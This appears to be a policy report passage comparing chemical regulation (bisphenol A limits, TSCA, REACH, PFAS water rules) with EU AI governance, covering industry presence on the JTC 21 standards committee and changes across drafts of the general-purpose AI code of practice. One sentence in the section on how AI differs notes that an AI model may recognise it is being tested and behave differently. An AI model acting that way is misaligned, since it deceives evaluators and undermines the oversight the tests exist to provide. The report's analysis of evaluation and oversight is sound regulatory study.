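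In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a daily intake limit for bisphenol A that was 20,000 times lower than its temporary limit of 2015. That year, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment used different studies and arrived at a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new one.

| Year | Agency | Daily limit per kilogram of body weight | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EFSA | 50,000 ng | Lower body and organ weights in rats and mice (Tyl) |
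| 2015 | EFSA, temporary | 4,000 ng | Kidney effects in mice (Tyl) |
| 2023 | EFSA | 0.2 ng | More Th17 cells in mice |
| 2023 | German institute | 200 ng | Lower sperm counts in rats |

The older exposure estimates that EFSA used put European adults' intake at 100 to 400 nanograms a day. That is 500 to 2,000 times EFSA's limit, but only half to twice the German limit.

The food safety commission of the German Research Foundation sided against EFSA. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody has shown that more Th17 cells in a mouse's spleen lead to disease, that the raw data are unavailable and that no other laboratory has confirmed the result. The article on the experiment didn't specify the animals' food, and standard rodent food often contains soy, which has oestrogen-like effects of its own. The commission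 wants regulators to be able to order a new, well-designed study when existing ones conflict this badly. That seems better than accepting or rejecting whole classes of studies, though people would first have to agree on the design.

In December 2024 the European Commission acted on EFSA's figure and banned BPA in nearly all materials that touch food (*Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190*, 2024). It chose a ban partly because no validated method could reliably measure amounts as small as the new limit implied. The ban exempts some filters and the linings of very large tanks. Companies that want to use certain other hazardous bisphenols must now apply for permission. The main transition period ended on 20 July 2026, but producers of some canned fruit, vegetables and fish have until January 2028 to stop introducing new BPA-lined packaging (Food Packaging Forum, *EU BPA ban reaches main transition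 deadline*).

Public worry had already helped bring about an EU ban on BPA in baby bottles in 2011, the kind of simple measure that public attention is supposed to produce. The 2023 limit is harder to explain with the theory, because few voters were following the choice of mouse studies, yet the result went heavily against plastics makers. It does fit the prediction about exceptions, since EFSA is a standing public body with its own expert panels. But the German dispute shows why a decision that hurts industry shouldn't automatically be counted as a gain for the public, because the limit may rest on an effect that doesn't harm anyone.

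### Who has to produce the data

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 left much of the burden of testing chemicals to the government. About 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without new tests. To order tests on one of them, the EPA had to issue a formal rule, after first finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that exposure was substantial and existing data were inadequate. Companies therefore had little reason to look for dangers, as McCarty's model of a firm that knows more than its regulator would predict. In nearly three decades, the EPA required tests on about 200 existing chemicals.

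The EU reversed the burden in 2006 with a law known as REACH, under the principle "no data, no market".

| | TSCA, 1976 | REACH, 2006 | US reform, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | Company notifies the EPA, which has 90 days to object; no standard set of safety tests | Company registers safety data before making or importing a tonne or more a year | EPA must reach a finding on risk before sale; still no standard set of tests |
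| Chemicals already on sale | Stay unless the EPA shows an unreasonable risk | Companies had to register them by 2018, with more data for larger volumes | EPA must evaluate priority chemicals by set deadlines |
| Further tests | EPA has to make a rule | EU chemicals agency can demand missing data | EPA can issue an order |

The 1976 law fits the prediction that public attention can get a rule passed more easily than it can shape the details. Congress passed the law after years of alarm about industrial pollution, but the EPA then struggled to use it. In 1991 a court struck down most of the agency's ban on asbestos, partly because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. The 2016 reform removed that requirement, and in 2024 the EPA banned the one kind of asbestos still in use. The chemical industry's main trade group supported the reform, which would override some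 of the restrictions that states had begun to pass. As with furniture, a business ally helped the public and got uniform rules in return.

REACH produced far more data, but companies still choose and pay the laboratories, and the law requires new toxicity tests to follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). It therefore doesn't solve the central problem in the BPA dispute, which was that companies could choose insensitive tests. A law that made AI developers prove their models safe would have the same weakness if each developer could choose how sensitive the tests were.

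### Limits on PFAS in drinking water

PFAS are a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. In April 2024 the EPA set the first national limits on six of them in American drinking water. The limit for the two best known, PFOA and PFOS, was 4 parts per trillion. MGM Law's *DC Panel Puts the Brakes on EPA's Attempt to Undo PFAS MCLs* (2026) describes this as the lowest level that current technology can reliably detect. A better measuring method could therefore justify a stricter limit.

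Three lesser-known chemicals each got a limit of 10 parts per trillion. The EPA also limited mixtures of these three and a fourth, PFBS, by means of a formula called the hazard index:

*PFHxS/10 + PFNA/10 + GenX/10 + PFBS/2000 ≤ 1*

Each name stands for the chemical's concentration in parts per trillion. Water with 8 parts per trillion each of PFHxS and PFNA would meet both individual limits but fail the index with a score of 1.6.

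After a change of president, the EPA announced in May 2025 that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, delay the compliance deadline from 2029 to 2031, and repeal the other four limits. In January 2026, a court already hearing a challenge to the rule by industry and water utilities refused the EPA's request to strike down those four. In March it also refused to put that part of the case on hold, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. The EPA formally proposed the delay and the repeal in May 2026, and the court heard oral arguments in September. The agency had finalised neither proposal by 21 November (Jones 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*), so the 2024 requirements still stood.

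The four limits under threat are mostly those voters are least likely to have heard of, and they include the only one set as a formula. This resembles the predicted drift in details, but there are other explanations. The EPA says the previous administration skipped a required round of public comment for these four, and the evidence of harm is older and stronger for PFOA and PFOS, whose limits are not among them. Attention had not clearly faded either. *Dems ask EPA to reconsider 'forever chemicals' rollback* (Willson, 2026) reports that 26 Democratic senators asked the agency to drop the repeal in August 2026. The change of government seems to have mattered more, as it probably did for Salmonella in poultry.

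The law has slowed the reversal. American drinking water law requires a revised standard to protect health at least as well as the old one. Liskow's *D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA’s Bid to Partially Vacate PFAS Drinking Water Rule* adds that a recent court decision limits the EPA's power to withdraw a final decision to regulate a contaminant. None of the five predictions includes this kind of protection. If the four limits survive, the theory will need to allow for laws that make it harder to weaken a rule than to strengthen it.

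Public testing is easier to undo because no court has to approve a survey's delay. Two former EPA officials said the Trump administration had stalled a survey of which industries release PFAS in their wastewater, according to PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (2026). Without the survey, regulators will know less about where the chemicals come from.

### Where AI differs

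Because a chemical doesn't change, a study of BPA from 1980 can still inform a limit, and EFSA could spend seven years on its latest review. TB 117 shaped what manufacturers put in sofas for more than 30 years. But AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a result for one model may not hold for the next. A safety group that wins a good AI test will probably have to defend or replace it soon, much as Blum's allies had to keep returning to vote down the candle test.

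Chemical doses also have agreed units, such as the nanogram. Scientists still disagree about how large people's doses are, and *Determining EDC exposure* argues that common indirect methods have made people's exposure to BPA look much lower than it is. An AI model's ability to break into a network has no agreed unit, because the score depends on the test protocol. It is therefore harder to write a limit for AI that a company can't satisfy by changing the test. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a mouse in a toxicity study can't do.

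One advantage for outsiders is that AI tests can be repeated quickly. A two-generation mouse study takes many months, while an evaluator with enough computing power might repeat a hacking test a hundred times in a day. If regulators disagreed about an AI test as badly as they did about BPA, they could often order a clarifying study like the one the German commission wanted and have the result within weeks.

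But an evaluator first needs access to the model. University scientists could buy BPA from a supplier and test it without the plastics industry's permission, which is why regulators had hundreds of independent studies to argue about. Outsiders can also test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For the most capable models, they depend on the company to grant access, especially before release. An AI law modelled on REACH would therefore produce plenty of company data and few independent results to compare them with, unless it also gave outside laboratories a right to test.

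## Counts and interviews: who sits on Europe's AI standards committee

Readers can usually find out who paid for a study on bisphenol A, but it is harder to find out who employs the people writing Europe's AI standards. JTC 21 keeps its member list on an online platform closed to outsiders, and the list shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not where the expert works. If Olson's theory is right, companies will fill most of the seats. To check this, researchers have had to work out the affiliations themselves, and their counts seem to contradict the figure the European Commission now cites.

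### How many experts come from industry

For *Bias baked in* (January 2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 or whom others described as taking part, and added a few from other websites. It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. Microsoft and IBM had four each.

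While writing a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, Mélanie Gornet joined the French standards body and took part in JTC 21's working group 4, which deals with foundational and societal questions (Gornet 2025, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*). Members of the group can see the names and email addresses of everyone registered for it. Gornet looked up all 218 people online and recorded each one's main affiliation.

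In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and said there were no official figures. Its later reply to the European Ombudsman cites a different result, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025.

| Count | People covered | Source of affiliations | Result |
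|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 143 people linked to JTC 21 online | LinkedIn and other websites | 55% companies and consultancies, 16% academia and think tanks, 9% civil society |
| Gornet | 218 people registered for working group 4 | Membership list and web searches | About 75% "private", with multinational companies making up almost a third of the total |
| JTC 21 questionnaire, cited by the European Commission | Experts who answered | Their own answers | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

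These results can all be correct because they use different categories. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample of 143 people, 65 worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If the questionnaire had placed all 65 outside industry, and only seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, a majority of the sample would have counted as outside industry. Gornet's "private" category covers everyone except government and academia, so it includes trade unions, consumer groups and the staff of standards bodies.

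The questionnaire result also depends on who answered. Suppose 110 of 200 experts worked in industry and 90 did not. If 40% of the industry experts and 60% of the others answered, 55% of the answers would come from outside industry. A trade union representative chairs the group that sent the questionnaire, and experts who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer it. The Commission's reply does not give the number of answers or a separate share for each category.

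LinkedIn has its own bias, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has an obvious reason to mention it, and one of Gornet's interviewees complained that people advertised their role without ever having contributed. The 143 people in the sample were also at most about two-thirds of the committee, since working group 4 alone had 218 registered members.

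Consultants may hide some of industry's presence too, because they don't have to say which client is paying them. Several of Gornet's interviewees said that large companies hire consultants to take part in the work, and one thought Chinese companies did this most.

Companies and consultancies together probably had a majority at the start of 2025, as the Commission thought at the time. The questionnaire makes it less certain that they still had one a few months later. It does not show that consumer groups and unions were as well represented by then, because its "more than half" figure combines four categories. Civil society made up 9% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, and partner organisations such as ANEC and the ETUC, which represent consumers and workers, had 12 of the 218 people in working group 4.

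Partner organisations can't vote on the drafts either. The national standards bodies vote, and a few publish the membership of the committees that decide their position. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry held more than half the seats on the French and British committees, and 30 of 52 in the Netherlands. Civil society held 4% of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones. These figures are more reliable than the LinkedIn count because they come from official lists.

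The European Commission defends industry's central role as reasonable because experts need technical knowledge to turn legal duties into specifications, and private companies are the main users of the finished standards. The Commission also declined to extend the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems. Excluding them would be a serious loss, since a committee without developers could easily write tests that nobody can run. But people who will never use the standard also have a stake in it, such as a job applicant rejected by an AI system. The need for expertise also doesn't explain why an expert's employer should be confidential.

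### Who does the work

Most people on these lists do very little. Gornet interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024, and one estimated that about fifteen people were really active across all the working groups. Many of the others read the emails and report back to their employers. An official on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. With so few writers, one hard-working union expert may matter more than dozens of company employees who only follow the discussion. A company could also dominate a draft with two or three people.

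Active membership takes a lot of time. One expert spent 300 hours a year on a single working group. Members who also follow the international AI committee of ISO and IEC can have up to 11 hours of meetings a week, and some admitted to joining two meetings at once on two computers. Large companies pay their experts for this time and often give them colleagues to share the work. Some also employ a chief standardisation officer, who decides which drafts matter and coordinates the company's position.

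Academics usually work alone and fit the meetings around teaching and research. Standards don't carry their authors' names, so a year of drafting adds nothing to a publication list. One researcher told Gornet that the work was putting an academic career at risk. Public grants pay for some travel, but applicants can't count on getting them.

Roberts and Ziosi heard much the same in interviews about international standards bodies, not JTC 21 itself. One interviewee contrasted people whom big technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. The 80 hours may be an exaggeration, but if the numbers were right, a committee with one of each would look balanced by headcount while the company's expert put in 94% of the hours. Another thought that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures.

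A company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies. One of Gornet's interviewees described presenting a proposal and seeing seven people from seven countries object within ten seconds. All seven worked for the same company and had the same team leader. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory an almost identical story. Both witnesses are anonymous, so they may be the same person. But other experts in both investigations reported similar behaviour, so the practice probably wasn't limited to a single incident.

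Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. They have to present the position their national committee has agreed, but a JTC 21 expert said a skilful delegate can still "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object".

Some companies with a large stake don't take part. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the international committees. These companies have no tradition of writing formal standards, and they prefer faster-moving groups that publish their own guidance. One of Gornet's interviewees complained that big European companies spend tens of millions on making AI robust but send nobody to help define robustness. Another blamed managers who ignore any benefit more than a year away. Many of these companies apparently don't know what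 they stand to gain, although Olson's inequality assumes that they do.

### What companies ask for

Experts from universities, consumer organisations and small firms told Gornet that large companies try to keep standards vague. They described companies arguing that a field was too immature for numerical measures, or sending comments that removed important words. One said an opponent could spend three hours on a single paragraph until other experts gave up and left. Consensus makes this possible because nobody can easily overrule a persistent objector.

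Most of this testimony comes from the companies' opponents. But an industry expert told Gornet, "When you are doing standardisation, you are doing lobbying." This admission is more convincing because the speaker had little to gain from it. Industry experts also said they bring practical knowledge nobody else has, and some experts from outside large companies agreed.

A vague standard doesn't always favor industry. Some civil society experts also wanted standards to require documentation and openness instead of numerical thresholds, because they didn't think a technical committee should decide how much discrimination is acceptable. Academic computer scientists wanted more technical detail to close loopholes. Small companies often preferred precise instructions because they can't afford lawyers to interpret general ones, though one expert warned that precise but badly chosen requirements could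 destroy companies. Researchers who count industry as one side, or assume everyone outside it wants a stricter text, would miss these differences.

Slow progress is equally hard to interpret. Some experts suspected companies of delaying the European standards so that international ones would replace them. Gornet and Roberts and Ziosi also found that newcomers slow the work by reopening nearly settled questions, so efforts to include more people can cause delay too.

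### Texts that arrive from ISO and IEC

JTC 21 often starts from a text that an international committee has already written. CEN's agreement with ISO gives international work priority as long as it meets European legal and market needs. Corporate Europe Observatory studied a progress chart that JTC 21's chair published in autumn 2024 and found that more than a third of the standards under development were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Seven of the ISO/IEC standards had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies.

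Many experts see nothing sinister in this. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that 80% of JTC 21's experts also sit on the international committee, and these experts would rather not write the same standard twice. Companies also find it cheaper to follow one standard than two. But consumer and union organisations that have a place at JTC 21 don't automatically get one at ISO or IEC. They therefore face the problem that Büthe and Mattli found among American manufacturers, who heard about international projects too late to shape them.

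The definition of transparency is an example of what counts of committee members can miss. JTC 21 adopted the international standard on AI terminology, and later European standards have to follow its definitions. An academic expert told Gornet that the standard's definition of transparency covers a system's outputs but not the system itself, which suits companies that don't want to give outsiders access. If that is right, a group writing a European standard on transparency can't easily use the word to demand such access. The complaint comes from one participant, and Gornet does not report how the companies justified the definition.

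### Why the Commission refused ISO/IEC 42001

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is the clearest test of whether a strong presence brings influence. Under the standard, a company sets its own performance requirements, writes them down and checks whether it has met them. An expert who worked on the standard told Gornet that leaving out thresholds keeps it independent of any particular technology.

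Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that big technology companies pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet this requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was JTC 21's editor for the European one.

The European Commission gave two reasons for refusing. The first was that the international standard's concept of risk centres on the organisation. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects older applicants. A company that considers only its own risk might compare the likely cost of lawsuits with the money the tool saves and decide to keep it. Under the Act, the company has to deal with the harm to the applicants even if the tool is profitable.

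The second reason was that the two management systems have different overall objectives. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, explained to Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 is about an organisation and its processes, while the Act is about products. A company could have well-run procedures and still sell a product that breaks the law. (Gornet describes the dispute as one about risk management under Article 9, but the Commission's own account names Article 17.)

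JTC 21's experts eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing what didn't. The argument delayed the start of work on the resulting standard, EN 18286, by more than a year. Anyone can now compare the two standards to see how much of the wording survived, but the comparison won't show who argued for each change.

The companies had more people, more experience and the editor's job, but they still didn't get the international standard accepted unchanged. The decisive opposition came from the Commission, which can deny a finished standard its legal effect. This fits the prediction that the public needs a standing expert organisation to win a technical point, but it doesn't show that consumer and union delegates have much influence of their own.

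### What consumer and union experts have achieved

Public concern about AI seems to have affected who takes part. Several of Gornet's interviewees said that consumer groups and unions participate much more in AI standards work than in other areas of computing, and one thought this was because these groups worry more about AI's dangers than about those of ordinary software. The Commission made a similar comparison with other product safety rules.

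Some of these groups also have official roles. The ETUC chairs the inclusiveness group, and ANEC recently joined it as co-chair. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) lists the group's aims, which include holding public workshops and proposing indicators that working groups can use to judge how inclusive they are. Chairing this group doesn't give the ETUC control over what a standard requires. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, has a more powerful position because it chairs working group 2, where experts draft the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Small firms may want clearer rules than Microsoft does, but they are also businesses that have to pay for the tests.

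Consumer and equality groups also contribute to the drafting. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that ANEC and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, were among the groups presenting reports at a JTC 21 plenary. Later that year, the ETUC mentioned several ANEC papers on how AI standards relate to the stages of a product's life. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference.

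Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor the Commission, in its reply to the Ombudsman, names a clause that consumer or union experts added, changed or lost. A civil society expert told Gornet that the strategy was to "contribute, contribute, contribute", but admitted that this gave little control over the final result. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said the effect of the extra participation would become clear only after the votes.

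The definition of risk comes closest to a win for the public. According to the expert who sat on both committees, the ISO/IEC definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights, and nobody had challenged it until it came up at JTC 21. The expert didn't say who raised the objection, which may have come from a consumer delegate, a Commission official or a company engineer.

Members who wanted more openness have had mixed results. Most working groups now expect experts to state their employer, so the groups' minutes contain better information on attendance than any of the counts. At plenary meetings, experts still only have to give their name and country. JTC 21 also rejected a proposal to record its meetings.

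To find out whether public-interest experts change the text, a researcher would need successive drafts, the comments on each and the committee's replies. These documents exist, but outsiders can't see them. A union expert could publish the changes the union had asked for, and readers could compare them with the final standard to see at least whether the union got what it wanted.

### The drafts in late 2026

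The Commission reviewed all the draft standards for the Act in February 2025, with about a dozen officials taking part. It found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. When it replied to the Ombudsman, it had no plans to write common specifications but was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

EN 18286 is still the most advanced of the standards. The drafts on cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*) and risk management both entered public enquiry in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard is scheduled for publication in January 2027, according to its catalogue entry. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives companies more time to prepare.

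JTC 21 originally planned a single "trustworthiness framework" to tie all the Act's requirements together. At the time of Gornet's interviews, it contained hundreds of requirements, and some experts hoped it would be published around June 2026. They described most of the requirements as high-level, and one said they introduce good practices without setting exact thresholds.

The law has the same gap. Corporate Europe Observatory recounts that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had already pointed out that much of the Act's wording is ambiguous. Article 9, for example, requires providers to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level. If the framework doesn't define that term either, each company will have to decide for itself what is acceptable.

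The cybersecurity draft may include the kind of pass mark that EN 18286 lacks. According to its catalogue entry, it offers objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves a particular security goal.

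## Comparing drafts: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

JTC 21 keeps its working drafts confidential, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI went through three published drafts before the final text, so anyone can see which duties became weaker or stricter between November 2024 and July 2025. Confidential lobbying papers obtained by campaigners also show what some companies had asked for.

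### Thirteen authors and about a thousand participants

The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen experts to write the code. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them partly for their independence, including having no financial interests at stake. Among them were Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Marta Ziosi, who wrote the interview study of AI standards bodies with Roberts. Nine of the thirteen wrote the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most capable models. Unlike the experts on JTC 21, the thirteen could write what they thought best even if someone persistently objected.

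Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening plenary online in September 2024. They could comment in writing or at meetings of four working groups, and the drafters received 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Companies that develop general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the drafters because, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the code is mainly addressed to them.

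That first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, about three weeks before the first draft came out. Like the studies of American rules, a comparison that starts with the first draft will therefore miss anything the companies achieved earlier.

### The dispute over access

*Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, argues that big technology companies used structural advantages to weaken the code. It draws on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the organisations reportedly invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations were limited to the plenaries and working groups, where nobody could unmute themselves or write in a chat. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool. Other participants voted on the questions,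 and the AI Office normally considered the top ten.

Participants also had trouble finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down every name she saw on the screen and looked the people up afterwards. Olson described how hard it is for large groups to organise, and the lack of a list made it harder.

Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible. The European Commission had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received any.

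Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a European Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had used the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's web page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which invited providers to dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation" and scheduled a fourth round for March 2025. The Commission's earlier explanation, that the code is mainly addressed to these companies, is a better defence, but it doesn't explain why others couldn't read the minutes.

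The authors had written in March that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible and planned to invite civil society organisations to further discussions. Google had the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement might be a compromise, since the AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all.

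Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments. One of the firms, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code, and another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, and their report gives no example of a summary that misrepresented a comment.

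A more serious allegation concerns the last few months of drafting, when the drafters were revising the text in private. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and shown the latest version only to them. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until that year, so he may have been well informed, but the article is an opinion piece and offers no documentary proof.

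### What changed between the drafts

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) left many questions open, so some later changes only filled gaps. The final safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025).

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Four: no separate entries for automated AI research or discrimination | The same four |
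| Other risks to fundamental rights | Company may add them | On a list "for potential consideration" | Company must consider them when it looks for further systemic risks |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Required unless the model is safe enough | Required, with two exceptions |
| Publication | Safety framework and model reports, with redactions | Information needed to assess or reduce risks | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risks |
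| Performance indicators | Planned | Dropped | None |

Campaigners most criticised the change on discrimination. The second draft, of December 2024, still had "large-scale, illegal discrimination" on the compulsory list. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for it to become optional, according to lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory saw. Rights groups wanted it to stay compulsory. In the third draft it moved to the optional list, so a company had to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

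Matching text like this shows that the authors and the companies ended up agreeing, but not that the companies caused the change. The authors may have been following the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can discriminate too, so a lawyer with no interest in Google's profits could have recommended the same edit. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need the authors' notes or their reply to the companies' request.

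The other side also has a good legal argument. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, points out that the Act's definition expressly includes effects on fundamental rights and that one of its recitals mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The drafters therefore had a choice under the law, and in March they chose the option that Google and Microsoft wanted.

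The final text partly reversed this change. Companies kept discrimination off the list of four compulsory systemic risks, but rights groups won a requirement that companies consider risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, when they search for other systemic risks. But each company judges the result for itself. If a developer finds that its new model ranks job applicants with foreign names lower, and older, weaker models do the same, the developer could conclude that the problem isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and stop there.

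The loss of performance indicators attracted less attention, though it may matter more for how strict the tests are. The first draft proposed three levels of detail: measures, sub-measures and indicators for judging whether a company had complied. In its example, a model with a certain dangerous capability would need certain safeguards, and those safeguards would have to satisfy certain indicators. It also asked readers how to tell whether an evaluation had been thorough enough. A minimum number of attempts in a hacking test could have been one such indicator.

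The third draft dropped the indicators, which LexisNexis (2025) described as a move from prescriptive rules to expectations about results. Under the final text, companies define their own risk levels, which must be measurable, but no outsider sets the level at which a model fails. This suited companies such as Meta, which had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. However, the drafters had worried from the start that detailed requirements would go out of date, a credible concern given that AI benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

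The public also lost some access to information. Under the first draft, companies would have published their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, leaving out only what was dangerous or commercially sensitive. The final text requires them to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. Companies had an obvious interest in this change, but so did anyone who feared that a detailed report would help an attacker, a danger the drafters had asked about in the first draft. The AI Office still gets the full documents and can make good use of them if it has enough staff, but a university researcher who wants to know how many attempts a company made may now have to rely on a summary that leaves the number out.

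Copyright holders are much better organised than the public, but successive drafts weakened their protections too. The second draft required companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. The third required them to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about those datasets. The final copyright chapter has no separate measure on such datasets. One participant from a non-profit group told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

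### Provisions that stayed strict

Outside evaluation is the best example of a duty that survived industry resistance. In the first draft, the amount of testing had only to be "sufficient", and the authors asked when it might be unnecessary or even counterproductive. By the final text it had become the normal rule. Qualified independent evaluators must test a model for systemic risks before release unless

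- the model is at least as safe as one whose risks the company has already assessed and found acceptable, or
- the company has searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to find one.

A company that uses the second exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions. The weak point is that the company still chooses its pre-release evaluator.

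Some other duties became more precise. The first draft set no deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The final text gives a company two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies must update the AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, much as the first draft proposed. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its own safety framework. Manipulation nevertheless stayed on the code's compulsory list, and OpenAI still signed the code.

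The independent authors don't deserve all the credit for this. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate their models and report serious incidents, so nobody writing the code could have left those duties out. Companies also already tested for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it was easy for them to accept a code that covered these risks.

Outside evaluation is harder to explain in this way. Article 55 doesn't mention it, and a recital lets companies choose between internal and independent testing. Companies could therefore argue that requiring outside evaluators went beyond the Act. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the working group responsible for the clause, had co-written a 2023 paper calling for outside scrutiny of the most advanced models. A committee of company employees working by consensus would probably have produced a weaker clause. But the same nine authors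 removed discrimination from the compulsory list, so their independence doesn't guarantee that a safeguard will survive. Their expertise may also have mattered, since several of them had worked on catastrophic risks for years.

The code's drafters also had to write something that companies would sign. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke". This gave developers a power they lack on a standards committee, where they can vote against a text but can't make it worthless by staying away. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its own position, because it could give the code general validity in the EU without the companies' consent. The Commission was also under pressure from the American government, which had written to object to the code, and from its own leaders' promises to make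 AI rules friendlier to innovation. Any of these pressures could have produced changes that look like the result of company lobbying.

### Who signed, and who interprets the code

The first 26 companies to sign included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, including Anthropic and IBM. Some small firms on an earlier version, such as Accexible, were no longer on it, but the best-known signatories remained.

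Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had reported it would. This is some evidence that xAI objected less to the safety duties than to other parts of the code. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either by January 2026, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

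As with a harmonised standard, a company that doesn't follow the code has to show that it complies in some other way, according to the European Commission. Meta therefore has to make its own case to the AI Office, while Google can point to the code. The difference will matter only if the AI Office examines both companies closely.

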